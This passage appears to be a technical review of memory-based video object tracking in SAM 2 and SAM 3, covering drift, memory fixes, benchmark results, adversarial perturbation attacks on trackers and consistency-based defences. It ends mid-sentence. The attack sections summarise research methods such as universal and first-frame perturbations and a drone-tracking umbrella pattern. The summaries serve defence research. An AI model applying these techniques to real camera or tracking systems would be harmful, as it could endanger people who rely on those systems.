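SAM 2 follows an object that someone has marked in the first frame with a click, a box or a mask. Its memory bank holds features of that frame and of a fixed number of recent frames, each combined with the object's mask. Ouyang and colleagues, and Alansari, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *SENTRY*, describe how the model processes each new frame:

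1. An image encoder turns the frame into a grid of features, with one list of numbers for each small patch.
2. The model compares each patch with the patches in the memory bank and adds information from those that match best.
3. A decoder proposes three masks and predicts the IoU of each with the object's true mask. It also estimates whether the object is visible.
4. The model outputs the mask with the highest predicted IoU.
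5. A memory encoder combines this mask with the frame's features and adds the result to the memory bank. The oldest of the recent entries drops out, but the first frame stays.

The decoder outputs several masks because a prompt can be ambiguous. *SAM 3* gives the example of a click on a bicycle tire, which could mean the tire or the whole bicycle.

The comparison in step 2 is called attention:

$$F = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

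Q describes the patches of the new frame, and K describes the stored patches. V holds the information the model retrieves, including whether each stored patch belonged to the object, and d is the length of each description. Softmax turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, so each new patch receives most of its information from stored patches that resemble it.

### How a wrong mask affects later frames

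Suppose SAM 2 is tracking a football player when a teammate runs in front. One candidate mask covers the visible half of the player and has a predicted IoU of 0.80. Another covers the teammate, who is fully visible, and has a predicted IoU of 0.85. SAM 2 outputs the teammate's mask because its predicted IoU is higher, then stores it in memory with the teammate as the object and the player as background.

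Suppose the memory bank holds the first frame and six recent ones, and the player's shirt matches equally well in all seven. Before the mistake, all seven stored masks include the shirt. After one wrong mask, the six correct entries receive 6/7 of the weight, or 86%. After six wrong masks, only the first frame's entry is still correct, and it receives 1/7, or 14%. At 30 frames per second, this takes a fifth of a second. Real attention weights are unequal, and the first frame may receive even less weight once the player has turned around.

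Alansari and colleagues call this reliance on confidence alone the dominant cause of drift when objects are hidden, move fast or have lookalikes nearby. Tracking can also fail gradually. *SAM2Dual* (Kim and Lim, 2026) shows a video of an elephant herd in which SAM 2 starts with an accurate mask of one elephant. By about frame 450, the mask has shrunk and lost its shape, and the model often fails to find the elephant when it reappears.

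### What SAM 3 adds

SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, uses the same type of tracker but stores only frames in which it detects the object with high confidence. This excludes many frames where the object is hidden, but a high-confidence mask of the wrong player can still enter the memory.

The larger change is a detector that searches every frame for all objects matching a phrase, such as "player in white". It doesn't use earlier frames, so the tracker's mistakes can't affect it. The tracker carries its existing masks forward into each frame, and the software matches them to the new detections by IoU. A detection that matches no track starts a new one.

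A track can continue without a matching detection, which protects the output from detector flicker. SAM 3's detector multiplies each object's own score by a shared score for whether the frame contains anything that fits the prompted phrase. If the shared score dips from 0.9 to 0.6, the combined score of a car whose own score is 0.8 falls from 0.72 to 0.48. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would miss every car with a similar score at once, but the tracker would still output their masks.

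False detections start tracks too. To find them, SAM 3 calculates a score for each track i between frames t and t′:

$$S_i(t,t') = \sum_{\tau=t}^{t'} \Delta_i(\tau)$$

Δ is +1 in a frame where the track matches a detection and −1 in any other frame. The appendix of *SAM 3* gives the rules that use this score, along with rules for correcting masks:

- **Confirmation:** The output waits 15 frames. SAM 3 removes a new track whose score over that window is below zero, so a track needs a match in at least half of the frames.
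- **Duplicates:** If two tracks overlap the same detection with an IoU of at least 0.1 in eight or more frames of the window, SAM 3 removes the newer track, provided that it started within the window.
- **Suppression:** If a track's score since its first frame is below zero, SAM 3 outputs an empty mask for it but keeps tracking.
- **Periodic replacement:** Every 16th frame, SAM 3 looks for detections that overlap a track with an IoU of at least 0.8. If both confidence scores are above 0.8, it restarts the tracker from the detector's mask.
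- **Loose masks:** If the box of the best-matching detection has an IoU below 0.85 with the track's box, SAM 3 also restarts the tracker from the detection.

The 15-frame wait lasts half a second at 30 frames per second, and 2.5 seconds at six frames per second, the rate of the paper's training videos. This delay is acceptable for video editing but too long for emergency braking.

The suppression rule could also delay an object's return to the output. Suppose an object matches a detection for 100 frames and then disappears for 150, so its score falls to −50. Even if the detector and tracker find it as soon as it reappears, the score takes 50 frames to return to zero. If the software applies the formula as written, a correctly tracked object would be missing from the output for more than a second and a half.

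Periodic replacement can't correct an identity switch, because the detector recognizes types of object, not individuals. If the track has jumped to a teammate, the detector's mask of the teammate will overlap the tracked mask almost perfectly. The rule would then store the detector's mask as a reliable reference, even though it shows the wrong player.

The test results fit this explanation. The table gives pHOTA and its two parts, detection and association, on three sets of videos, with and without the rules. Human scores are in parentheses.

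| Videos | Overall | Detection | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-V | 55.9 → 58.0 (70.5) | 37.9 → 40.9 (55.5) | 83.4 → 83.4 (90.2) |
| YT-Temporal-1B | 67.8 → 69.9 (78.4) | 57.1 → 60.2 (68.8) | 81.2 → 81.7 (89.7) |
| SmartGlasses | 61.6 → 63.6 (72.3) | 47.0 → 50.0 (58.8) | 81.2 → 81.5 (89.4) |

The rules raised detection by about three points on every set. They raised association by at most half a point, although human annotators were seven to eight points ahead on it. The researchers switched all the rules off together, so the test doesn't show which of them helped.

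The memory matters more for keeping track of each object's identity than for detecting objects. When the researchers replaced the memory-based tracker with one that links detections by simpler matching, association scores fell by about 5 points on two of the sets and by 10 on SmartGlasses, while detection scores hardly changed. But the task covers videos of at most 30 seconds, so we can learn little from these scores about tracking objects that leave view for a long time.

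SAM 3 also tracks each object separately, so it can't use information from one track to resolve a mix-up in another, and the computation it needs grows with the number of objects. To run at 30 frames per second, it needs two H200 graphics processors for 10 objects and eight for 64.

SAM 3.1, the faster version of SAM 3 with a shared memory, came out on March 27, 2026. Its main benefit seems to be speed, though Meta also reports better results on six of seven benchmarks for video object segmentation. Labellerr's *SAM 3.1 vs SAM 3 Faster Video Tracking*, a vendor's blog post, reports a 2.0-point gain on MOSEv2 but mixed results on SAM 3's own video benchmark.

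### Checking a mask before storing it

Several 2026 methods try to make SAM 2's memory more reliable. SENTRY, by Alansari and colleagues, changes step 4 of the loop, in which the model chooses a mask. It adds more candidates to the decoder's three by segmenting everything in the frame and keeping the regions that look most like the original target. SENTRY then tracks each candidate backward through the previous ten frames and compares its path with the target's recent path:

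$$\mathrm{Sim} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=t-10}^{t-1}\mathrm{IoU}\big(b^k,\, b^k_{\text{target}}\big)$$

Here b is the candidate's box in frame k. In the football example, the path of the teammate's mask leads back to where the teammate was, so its similarity might be 0.1. The half-hidden player's mask might have a similarity of 0.8, so SENTRY would store it despite its lower predicted IoU. SENTRY also tracks rejected candidates as known distractors and compares new candidates with their paths.

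Alansari and colleagues added SENTRY to five SAM 2-based trackers, tested them on nine benchmarks, and reported consistent gains. SENTRY needs no training, and with the large SAM 2 model it runs at 32.8 frames per second on an A100 graphics processor.

The check depends on the recent path being right. Once the tracker has stored the teammate's masks for ten frames, the reference path is the teammate's, and the check starts to favor the wrong player. A long absence is also a problem because, if no candidate fits, SENTRY moves the last mask to where the object's earlier motion suggests it should be, and this mask can enter the memory. If a van is hiding a cyclist, the stored features could be the van's.

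### Separating recent frames from older ones

SAM2Dual, by Kim and Lim, changes which frames the memory holds but not how the mask is chosen. A short-term bank holds the last seven frames, and a long-term bank holds seven entries taken ten frames apart. The model combines the results from both, giving the short-term result 63% of the weight. SAM2Dual also uses an image-captioning model on the first five frames to find one word for the target, such as "car". It then gives extra weight to stored patches that match the word.

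The table gives the J&F scores that Kim and Lim report.

| Version | MOSEv2 | LVOSv2 | PUMaVOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 2 | 49.33 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Two memory banks | 50.4 | 82.9 | 80.7 |
| Word only | 49.33 | 82.3 | 81.0 |
| Both | 50.65 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Most of the gain comes from the second memory bank. The word adds little because it applies equally to every elephant in the herd.

The gain also depends on the settings. Kim and Lim tried 27 combinations of settings on the LVOSv2 training videos, where plain SAM 2 scored 92.3. Only six scored higher, and 18 scored lower. They chose the best, which scored 92.8.

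One PUMaVOS video shows a weakness of storing frames on a fixed schedule. The target is a shoe, but with the long-term bank, the mask gradually spreads to the whole person, probably because the bank stored an inaccurate mask and kept using it. The schedule also ignores whether the target is visible. Seven entries ten frames apart reach back only 70 frames, so if the target were out of view for that long (2.3 seconds at 30 frames per second), all seven would be replaced by frames that don't show it.

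### Anchoring the memory to the target

Lean-SAM2, by Ouyang and colleagues, is mainly meant to make SAM 2 faster. An earlier method, Efficient-SAM2, saved time by using only the stored patches that received the most attention. If attention shifts to a distractor, the model can lose the patches that show the target.

Lean-SAM2 takes 8 to 64 patches of the object in the first frame as anchors. It multiplies each stored patch's attention by a number between 1 and 3 that rises with the patch's similarity to the anchors. If a referee's patch has an attention of 1.0 and a similarity of 0, and the tracked player's patch has 0.75 and 0.9, their final scores are 2.0 and about 2.2, so the player's patch ranks higher. Like the word in SAM2Dual, the anchors help least when the distractor looks like the target. A patch of a teammate in the same shirt, with an attention of 1.0 and a similarity of 0.8,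 would score 2.8 and still outrank the player's patch.

Lean-SAM2 also condenses older frames into a summary and keeps up to three entries in which the object was clearly visible. With the large model, it ran 1.41 times as fast as SAM 2 and scored 5.0 points higher than Efficient-SAM2 on LVOSv2. But it scored slightly lower than SAM 2 on four of five datasets, including LVOSv2 (83.6 against 84.2) and MOSEv2 (48.5 against 49.4).

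In a separate test with a smaller model, two of Lean-SAM2's shortcuts lowered accuracy on LVOSv2. Discarding patches alone lowered the score from 83.6 to 80.8. Sending only part of each frame through the full image encoder, and the rest through a simpler network, lowered it to 81.4. Condensing older frames and keeping the clear views, without either shortcut, raised it to 84.5.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the model has the same name. For the large version of SAM 2.1, an update of SAM 2, Ouyang and colleagues report 84.2 on LVOSv2, while *SAM 3* reports 79.6. That difference is several times the gain from SAM2Dual. The SAM 3 model scored 88.5 in the same paper that gives SAM 2.1 79.6, so moving to the newer model probably helps more than any of these changes to SAM 2's memory.

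### The August 2026 MOSEv2 challenge

In August 2026, seven teams appeared on the leaderboard of a challenge based on MOSEv2, the benchmark in which objects often disappear and return. The challenge identified each target with a mask in the first frame instead of a phrase. Given a mask, SAM 3 works mainly as a memory-based tracker, without the routine corrections from its detector.

The winner was VOS-Agent, by Wu and colleagues. It sorts targets into three groups by their first-frame mask and treats each group differently:

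- **Tiny targets:** A separate tracker, SUTrack, follows the target's box alongside SAM 3. If the two disagree and SUTrack is confident, SAM 3 restarts from SUTrack's box.
- **Targets with a distinguishing feature:** Qwen3.5, a vision-language model with 397 billion parameters, writes a description of a target that has, for example, a logo or printed text. It then searches each later frame for an object that fits. If its answer and SAM 3's disagree, it compares both with the original target and chooses one.
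- **Regular targets:** SAM 3 tracks them without help.

The runner-up, by Gao, Li and Han (2026), in *Competitive Memory Readout for Robust Video Object Segmentation*, is a fine-tuned version of SAM 3 that changes how the model uses its memory. SAM 3's detector finds other objects of the target's class, and the model stores them as competitors. For each patch of a new frame, the method compares the match with the target, r_T, with the match with the competitors, r_C, and multiplies the evidence for the target by

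$$g = \sigma\left(\frac{r_T - r_C}{\tau}\right)$$

The function σ gives a number between 0 and 1, and τ controls how sharply it changes. With τ at 1, a patch keeps 12% of its evidence for the target if it matches a competitor better by 2, and 88% if it matches the target better by 2. A second rule restores some of the evidence when the suppression is strong, so the model doesn't miss a faint or returning target.

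*SAM3Dual* (Kim, Kim and Lim, 2026) came third by adding a long-term memory to SAM 3. The table compares the three entries with partial versions of VOS-Agent that Wu and colleagues ran on the same test set.

| System | Overall | Disappearance | Reappearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS-Agent (1st) | 69.82 | 79.12 | 34.87 |
| Gao and colleagues (2nd) | 66.20 | 81.57 | 26.88 |
| SAM3Dual (3rd) | 64.37 | 80.26 | 27.53 |
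| SAM 3 alone | 62.49 | 78.93 | 25.31 |
| SAM 3 with Qwen3.5 | 67.07 | 79.12 | 31.24 |

Adding Qwen3.5 raised the reappearance score by 5.9 points, and SUTrack raised it by another 3.6. The two together raised the disappearance score by only 0.2 points. VOS-Agent's advantage over SAM 3 therefore comes partly from finding targets again and hardly at all from recognizing that they are gone. VOS-Agent also takes a lot of compute, because a very large model has to search every frame for some of the targets.

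The runner-up shows the opposite pattern, gaining 2.6 points over SAM 3 alone on disappearance but only 1.6 on reappearance. Suppressing competitors could explain this, because when the target is absent, a tracker's most likely mistake is to mark a similar object. But Gao and colleagues didn't test their method without the competitors, so the fine-tuning may account for some or all of the gain.

### Why return is harder than absence

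All seven entries scored above 71 on disappearance, but none reached 35 on reappearance, and the bottom four scored about 12 to 15. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which gives an empty mask full marks while the object is absent.

When a target reappears, the tracker has to detect that it is back, distinguish it from similar objects and outline it accurately. Suppose it detects 70% of returns, picks the right object in 70% of those cases and then draws masks with an average score of 0.8. Its reappearance score would be only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.39. If it picks the wrong object, that object also enters the memory, so one mistake can make the masks wrong for the rest of the target's time in view.

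While an object stays in view, it's usually close to where it was in the previous frame, which helps the tracker find it. After an absence, it may return on the other side of the picture, from another angle or in different light. Kim and colleagues found that SAM3Dual often failed when a target returned far from its old position and a lookalike was present. The model's memory still held the target's earlier appearance, but the lookalike matched that too.

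VOS-Agent only partly solves this problem. SUTrack searches an area around its previous box, so it could miss a tiny target that returns elsewhere. Qwen3.5 can search the whole frame, but only for targets with a distinguishing feature. For regular targets, the system has no better way to handle a return than SAM 3 does.

Another approach is to look for the target in later frames before tracking begins. For the spring 2026 MOSEv2 challenge, Gao, Li and Han ran SAM 3's detector over the whole video to find objects of the target's class (*Re-Prompting SAM 3 via Object Retrieval*, 2026). They compared these objects with the target in the first frame and with flipped and rotated copies of it. They then used the three best matches from different parts of the video as extra starting masks. This method can't run live because it needs future frames.

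In one example, the extra masks let SAM 3 recover a target it otherwise lost. The full system came third, with an overall score of 51.17. It had the best disappearance score of the five listed entries, at 66.23, but only the fourth-best reappearance score, at 32.60. The winner scored 56.91 overall, 62.09 on disappearance and 44.11 on reappearance.

The 13-point rise in the best overall score between spring and August is not a reliable measure of how much trackers improved. Reports from both challenges call their data the MOSEv2 test set, but they don't establish that the videos were the same. The scores suggest that either the videos or the scoring changed. SAM 3 with no additions scored 62.49 on the August test, more than five points above the spring winner's score. The best reappearance score also fell by almost ten points while the best overall score rose.

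## Attacks on consistency, and consistency as a defence

A wrong mask that enters a tracker's memory by accident can spoil many later frames. An attacker can cause the same failure on purpose with an adversarial perturbation, a change to the input that is hard for a person to see but makes a model fail. Natural noise can be much stronger yet do less harm, because it isn't designed to exploit the model's weaknesses.

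Researchers usually limit the perturbation δ by its largest effect on any color value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Color values run from 0 to 255, so a limit ε of 10/255 means that no red, green or blue value can change by more than 10 steps, about 4% of the range.

A threat model states what the attacker can change and what the attacker knows. Recent attacks on trackers use three kinds of change:

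- A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every frame of every video.
- A per-video perturbation is a pattern for one video, which the attacker adds to all of its frames.
- A first-frame perturbation changes only the frame in which the user marks the object. All later frames stay clean.

The attacks on SAM 2 and SAM 3 below assume that the attacker has the model's weights while preparing the pattern. This is realistic because Meta publishes the weights. The attacker must also be able to alter the video before the model receives it, which is easier with an uploaded file than with a live camera.

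First-frame attacks are older than SAM 2. The 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* describes one in which a patch in the first frame makes a tracker lose its target in later frames.

### One pattern for every video

Zhou, Hu and colleagues presented UAP-SAM2, a universal perturbation against SAM 2, in *Vanish into Thin Air* (October 2025). They first tested older attacks. One of these, DarkSAM, targets the original SAM, which handles only still images. It cut SAM's performance on two datasets by 98.25%, but SAM 2's by only 22.26%.

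They attribute the difference partly to SAM 2's memory, which they tested in two ways. Adding noise to one randomly chosen middle frame had little effect on the masks. Disturbing the features that SAM 2 had stored from earlier frames damaged the current mask noticeably more. Both results are shown through example images, which don't measure how much the damage differed. The researchers acknowledge that SAM 2's newer design and more varied training data may also have made it more robust.

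UAP-SAM2 is therefore designed to make the object look like background to the model within each frame, and to make the model's features differ more from one frame to the next. The table gives the mIoU of the smallest SAM 2 model on video under attack, with a point prompt and a perturbation limit of 10/255. Without an attack, the SAM 2 models averaged above 76% over video and still images.

| Attack | YouTube-VOS | DAVIS | MOSE |
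|---|---|---|---|
| DarkSAM | 67.5% | 57.0% | 52.0% |
| UAP-SAM2 | 37.0% | 42.5% | 33.7% |

The researchers say that UAP-SAM2 does more damage on video than on still images, which would support the idea that it disrupts consistency across frames. Their averages fit this claim in five of six combinations of model and prompt. The exception is SAM 2.1 with point prompts, where mIoU after the attack was lower on images (39.2%) than on video (49.0%). The test clips also had only 15 frames, too few to show whether SAM 2 would have recovered later.

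Two common defenses failed. One was pruning, which sets the model's smallest weights to zero. The other was corrupting the input with spatter or oversaturated colors to try to mask the pattern. Both lowered accuracy on clean video and barely changed accuracy under attack.

SAM 3 is also vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdvPCS, which lowers the detector's confidence that the prompted object is present. On video, UAP-SAM2 reduced SAM 3's average mIoU from 77.7% to 29.8%, and AdvPCS reduced it to 18.3%. With text prompts, AdvPCS reduced SAM 3's score from 68.5% to zero and SAM 3.1's from 68.7% to 1.3%.

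More precise prompts gave some protection. On YouTube-VOS, SAM 3 kept an mIoU of 39.6% under AdvPCS when the prompt was a box, but only 6.3% when it was a point.

### Pushing the tracker toward other objects

UAP-SAM2 tries to make the object vanish. In November 2026, Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues presented DistractAttack in *Distractors are the Real Enemy*. This attack also tries to move the mask onto something else. As SAM 2 becomes less confident, its candidate masks disagree more and its attention spreads outside the target. DistractAttack uses these signs to find regions that the model could confuse with the target, then weakens the evidence for the target and strengthens the evidence for those regions.

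The researchers use two error rates to separate wrong objects from missing ones. Among the frames in which the target is visible, let T be the number in which the tracker's box overlaps the true box at all, D the number in which it outputs a box with no overlap, and M the number in which it outputs nothing. The drift-rate error (DRE) and not-reported error (NRE) are

$$\text{DRE} = \frac{D}{T+D+M}, \qquad \text{NRE} = \frac{M}{T+D+M}$$

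Suppose a football player is visible in 100 frames. If the tracker's box overlaps the player in 70, is on a distant teammate in 20 and is missing in 10, the DRE is 20% and the NRE is 10%. The DRE can miss identity errors in a crowd, because a box around a teammate counts as correct if it overlaps the player's box at all.

The table gives results for the large SAM 2.1 model. Average overlap, DRE and NRE come from 104 tracking clips of 100 frames each, and J&F comes from 100 segmentation clips of the same length. The limit was 8/255 for changes to the whole video and 4/255 for changes to the first frame. The researchers recomputed UAP-SAM2 for each video to make the comparison fair.

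| Attack | Frames changed | Average overlap | DRE | NRE | J&F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.836 | 0.68% | 0.42% | 87.2 |
| UAP-SAM2 | All | 0.689 | 2.47% | 2.16% | 58.7 |
| DistractAttack | All | 0.420 | 10.83% | 15.77% | 51.0 |
| UAP-SAM2 | First only | 0.245 | 1.39% | 50.54% | 33.4 |
| DistractAttack | First only | 0.076 | 9.28% | 65.73% | 19.6 |

Changing only the first frame did more damage than changing all of them, even at half the limit. This may be partly because the whole-video attack uses a single pattern that has to work on 100 different frames, and the researchers stopped optimizing after ten rounds. With 15 rounds, the average overlap under the whole-video attack fell from 0.420 to 0.343, while the first-frame result hardly changed.

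In most failures, the model lost the target completely. After a first-frame attack, SAM 2.1 output nothing in about two thirds of the frames in which the target was visible, and followed something else in about a tenth. Drift was more common than disappearance only in the whole-video attack on UTB180, a set of underwater videos chosen for their many distractors. There, the drift rate (DRE) was 18.37% and the disappearance rate (NRE) was 10.01%.

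Patterns computed for one tracker also worked, unchanged, on SAM 2.1 and four of its variants with different rules for motion or memory. Average overlap was 0.076 to 0.192 under first-frame attacks and 0.447 to 0.642 under whole-video attacks. All these trackers use the same SAM 2.1 weights, so this is weak evidence that the patterns would work on an unrelated model. The results do show that changing the memory rules gives little protection. DAM4SAM, whose memory is designed to handle distractors, resisted first-frame attacks best, but its tracking still got much worse.

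Gebremedhin and colleagues tested two defenses and recomputed the attack against each. One retrained part of the image encoder on manipulated frames, and the other gave less weight to memories in which the model had low confidence. Together they raised the average overlap from 0.420 to 0.532 under the whole-video attack, but only from 0.076 to 0.133 under the first-frame attack.

### Why first-frame attacks looked weak

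In 2025, Zhou and colleagues concluded that attacking the first frame has limited effect. Gebremedhin and colleagues later found, using a very different test, that the effects of such an attack last throughout the clip.

| | Test by Zhou and colleagues | Test by Gebremedhin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Frames changed | The first, then all later frames with the same pattern | The first only |
| Objective | DarkSAM's, designed for still images | Disrupting SAM 2's tracking of the target |
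| Information used | The first frame | The first frame, plus up to 20 frames of clean video in the strongest version |
| Limit on the change | Up to 32/255 | 4/255 |
| Evidence | Example images | Scores on 204 clips |

So the 2025 test measured whether a pattern made for one frame would also work on others, using an objective that does not account for memory. When Gebremedhin and colleagues applied DarkSAM's objective to the first frame, the average overlap fell only from 0.836 to 0.803, which fits the earlier finding. But J&F on the segmentation clips fell from 87.2 to 57.6, so even this attack did considerable harm there.

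Shen, Liu and Ding (2026) provide a more direct comparison in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*. They trained three universal perturbations against SAM 3 and applied each to different frames of the DAVIS videos. Without an attack, J&F was 92.2.

| Frames used to train the pattern | Attack on first frame only | Attack on later frames only | Attack on all frames |
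|---|---|---|---|
| First | 47.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Later | 70.1 | 13.6 | 28.9 |
| Both | 23.3 | 9.6 | 8.4 |

Changing only the first frame can leave J&F at 70.1 or lower it to 23.3, depending on how the attacker trained the pattern. These patterns are universal, so the attacker doesn't need access to the individual video to cause a lasting effect.

Shen and colleagues also explain why SAM 3 can recover from earlier attacks. An attack can make the output mask empty while the probabilities used to compute it still contain a faint outline of the object. SAM 3 also uses those probabilities when it writes to memory, so it may find the object again later. Their attack, AUV, targets the stored memory instead of the mask.

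The researchers measured how long an attack lasts by the share of frames, among those SAM 3 normally tracks, in which the attack at least halved the score. With a mask as the prompt, this share was 35.9% for the UAP-SAM2 attack and 89.2% for the AUV attack. When the attack began only at frame 20, the shares in the remaining frames were 43.6% and 88.1%, so a clean first frame in memory doesn't protect SAM 3 from an attack that continues through every later frame. AUV also remained effective when the researchers randomly dropped memory entries or periodically gave SAM 3 a correct mask.

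These results fit how SAM 2's memory works. A disturbed middle frame is only one of several that SAM 2 uses, so the others average out its effect, and it soon drops out of memory. A disturbed first frame stays in memory and is the only memory available for the second frame, so it can spoil the next mask that SAM 2 stores, which preserves the disturbance.

How a model combines frames also seems to affect its robustness in video classification. *VCR-Bench* (2026) reports that attacks aimed at a chosen wrong label succeeded more than 60% of the time against many classifiers. TAdaFormer, which adapts how it combines information over time, was the most resistant, and successful attacks on it required more visible changes.

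### Using inconsistency to detect an attack

If an attack makes the output inconsistent, a program can check for it. *SoK* (2022), a survey of security in autonomous driving, defines consistency checking as comparing information that may have been attacked with other measurements, ideally independent ones, or with properties that should not change.

An early example for video is AdvIT, by Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*. It checks a frame in three steps:

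1. Use optical flow to warp earlier frames so that each predicts the current one. These predictions are called pseudo frames.
2. Run the model on the current frame and on the pseudo frames.
3. Compare the outputs, and flag the current frame if they differ too much.

AdvIT warps earlier images into pseudo frames and labels those, whereas the warped mIoU warps the earlier labels themselves. A perturbation only in the current frame is missing from the pseudo frames, so the model's labels for the two should differ.

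Xiao and colleagues report detecting more than 95% of manipulated frames across segmentation, pose estimation, object detection and action recognition. Each check took between 0.03 and 0.4 seconds, which they call real-time, although 0.4 seconds is 12 frames at 30 frames per second.

Stronger perturbations were harder to detect in some tasks. For object detection with one earlier frame, the chance that AdvIT ranked a manipulated frame as more suspicious than a clean one fell from 98.3% when the perturbation limit was 2 color steps to 83.5% when it was 32. Using five earlier frames raised the 83.5% to about 95%.

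*AdvIT* also reports almost the same detection rate against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the check and tries to pass it. But in the supplement's formula, this attacker changes only the current frame. The earlier frames stay clean, so the attacker can influence the pseudo frames only by misleading the optical flow. A universal perturbation is in every frame, so the pseudo frames would contain warped copies of it. If the copies still fool the model, it makes the same mistake on every image and the check finds agreement.

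*Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019) describes a defence that detects manipulated videos by comparing neighbouring frames, then reduces the perturbation with filters over space and time.

### Replacing doubtful regions with earlier evidence

A model can also use earlier frames to correct its output without detecting whether an attack has occurred. Sämann, Amende and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Semantic Video Segmentation through Confidence-based Feature Map Warping*, warp a segmentation model's class scores from the two previous frames into the current one. They first adjust the model's confidence values to better match its accuracy, and slightly reduce the confidence of the older frames.

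Where the current confidence is above a threshold, the method keeps the current scores. Elsewhere, it mixes in earlier scores if they have higher confidence. If the current confidence at a pixel is 0.6 and the reduced earlier confidence is 0.8, the weight on the current scores is

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.8} \approx 0.43$$

and the earlier scores get the other 0.57. This needs no retraining.

The test used 1,200 frames from a drive through a German city. About a third had artificial damage, including random patterns, simulated transmission errors and adversarial patches. The damage lowered mIoU from 62.39% to 57.51%, and the method brought it back to 59.86%, recovering about half the loss. On undamaged frames, it raised mIoU to 63.20%. Results for poles got slightly worse in both cases, probably because of flow errors.

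Sämann and colleagues don't report results for the adversarial patches separately, and they took the correct labels from another model. They also didn't test an attacker who knew about the method. Such an attacker could aim for a wrong label with confidence above the threshold, which was 80% for the damaged frames, because the method then ignores all earlier evidence.

### Attackers who keep the output consistent

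Later detectors share this weakness when they check only for sudden changes. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) presents a defence that saves time by running its slower second stage only when detections become inconsistent over time. An attack that changed the detections gradually could avoid triggering that stage.

*AD²* (2026), which presents a detector for complete driving systems, argues that attacks designed to evade consistency checks may need too much computation for real-time use. This is plausible if the attacker has to compute a new perturbation for every frame. The argument doesn't apply to a universal perturbation, which the attacker computes beforehand.

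Consistency can help an attacker evade detection. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts objects' boxes only slightly instead of making objects vanish or change class. PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's box moves as its class normally does, detected the attack in 4 of 400 scenes.

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested consistency checks on drones that follow a person. The attack uses a printed pattern on an umbrella to make the tracker's bounding box too small, so the drone flies closer. The paper compared an ordinary version of the pattern with one designed to keep the outputs consistent. VOGUES, the second check in the table, compares the tracker's box with a separate detector's and examines the person's pose over time. The table shows average alarm rates over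 four trackers.

| Situation | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tracking | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Plain umbrella | Not reported | 66.3% |
| Ordinary attack | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Attack designed for consistency | 2.8% | 52.4% |

When the attacker stayed consistent, the share of successful attacks fell by at most about ten percentage points for any tracker, and for some it rose.

VOGUES raised more alarms than PercepGuard against the consistent attack because the pattern had to fool a separate object detector as well as the tracker, and often failed. But VOGUES raised even more alarms for a plain umbrella, so an operator couldn't use those alarms to identify an attack.

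## Rules and monitors for impossible changes

Most inconsistent outputs are mistakes a model makes with no attacker involved. Many describe events that can't happen, such as a parked car that vanishes for a thirtieth of a second. An engineer who can describe such an event can write a program that searches the outputs for it, even without knowing the correct labels.

### Model assertions

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues call such a program a model assertion in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020). The assertion takes a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a severity score for a suspected error, with 0 meaning no suspected error.

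For flicker, the engineer chooses a time T, and each object may appear or disappear at most once in any window of T seconds. In pseudocode:

```
flicker(recent_frames, T):
    suspects = 0
    for each object number output in the last T seconds:
        present = for each of those frames, yes or no
        changes = count of neighboring entries that differ
        if changes > 1:
            suspects = suspects + 1
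    return suspects
```

Suppose a car scores 0.52, 0.48 and 0.53 in three frames, with a threshold of 0.5. It counts as present, then absent, then present again, and these two changes trigger the assertion. A car that drives into view and stays there changes only once, so it doesn't trigger the assertion.

If T is too long, the flicker assertion can flag correct outputs. Suppose a cyclist rides behind a van for 40 frames at 30 frames per second. A two-second window can contain both the disappearance and the return, so the assertion would flag the output even though it is correct. A one-second window is too short to contain both, so the assertion doesn't fire. The video also needs a high enough frame rate. Kang and colleagues didn't use the assertion on the driving dataset nuScenes, which has labels for only two frames per second.

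The assertion also depends on the tracker giving an object the same number when it returns. If the returning car gets a new number, the old number disappears once and the new one appears once, so the assertion misses the flicker.

The flicker assertion took 18 lines of code, or 60 with its helper functions. To measure precision, Kang and colleagues hand-checked 50 random cases flagged by each assertion. The detector's output was wrong in 96% of the flicker cases. In the rest, boxes had been matched incorrectly between frames. Across six assertions, precision ranged from 88% to 100%. With only 50 cases, the flicker assertion's true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 99.5%. Precision doesn't measure how many errors an assertion misses.

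Some of the flagged errors had high confidence, up to the 94th percentile of all boxes. A monitor that flags only uncertain outputs would miss these errors.

### Flagged frames as training data

Kang and colleagues used the flagged frames for training in two ways. In the first, an algorithm chose frames for people to label, favoring those flagged by assertions that had fired less often after the previous round of training. On video of a street at night, the detector reached a mean average precision of 62% with 40% fewer labels than when the researchers chose frames at random or by the model's uncertainty.

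The second way needs no human labels. One correction rule replaces an object's inconsistent class labels with its most common one, and another fills in missing boxes from nearby frames. The researchers trained the detector on 1,000 frames from the same street camera, including 750 that the flicker assertion had flagged. Mean average precision on a different day's video rose from 34.4 to 49.9. The paper reports a relative gain of 46%, though the rounded scores give 45%.

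The original detector was trained on still photographs, so part of the gain may come from training on that camera's footage rather than from the correction rule. The model can also learn a mistake from the rule if an object's most common label is wrong.

### Stating a rule exactly

Temporal logic is a way to write requirements about time as formulas with one exact meaning. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, developed a version for object detection and tracking, called Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). One of their rules requires every new object to get a class within one second and then keep it until it disappears. As a formula, it is

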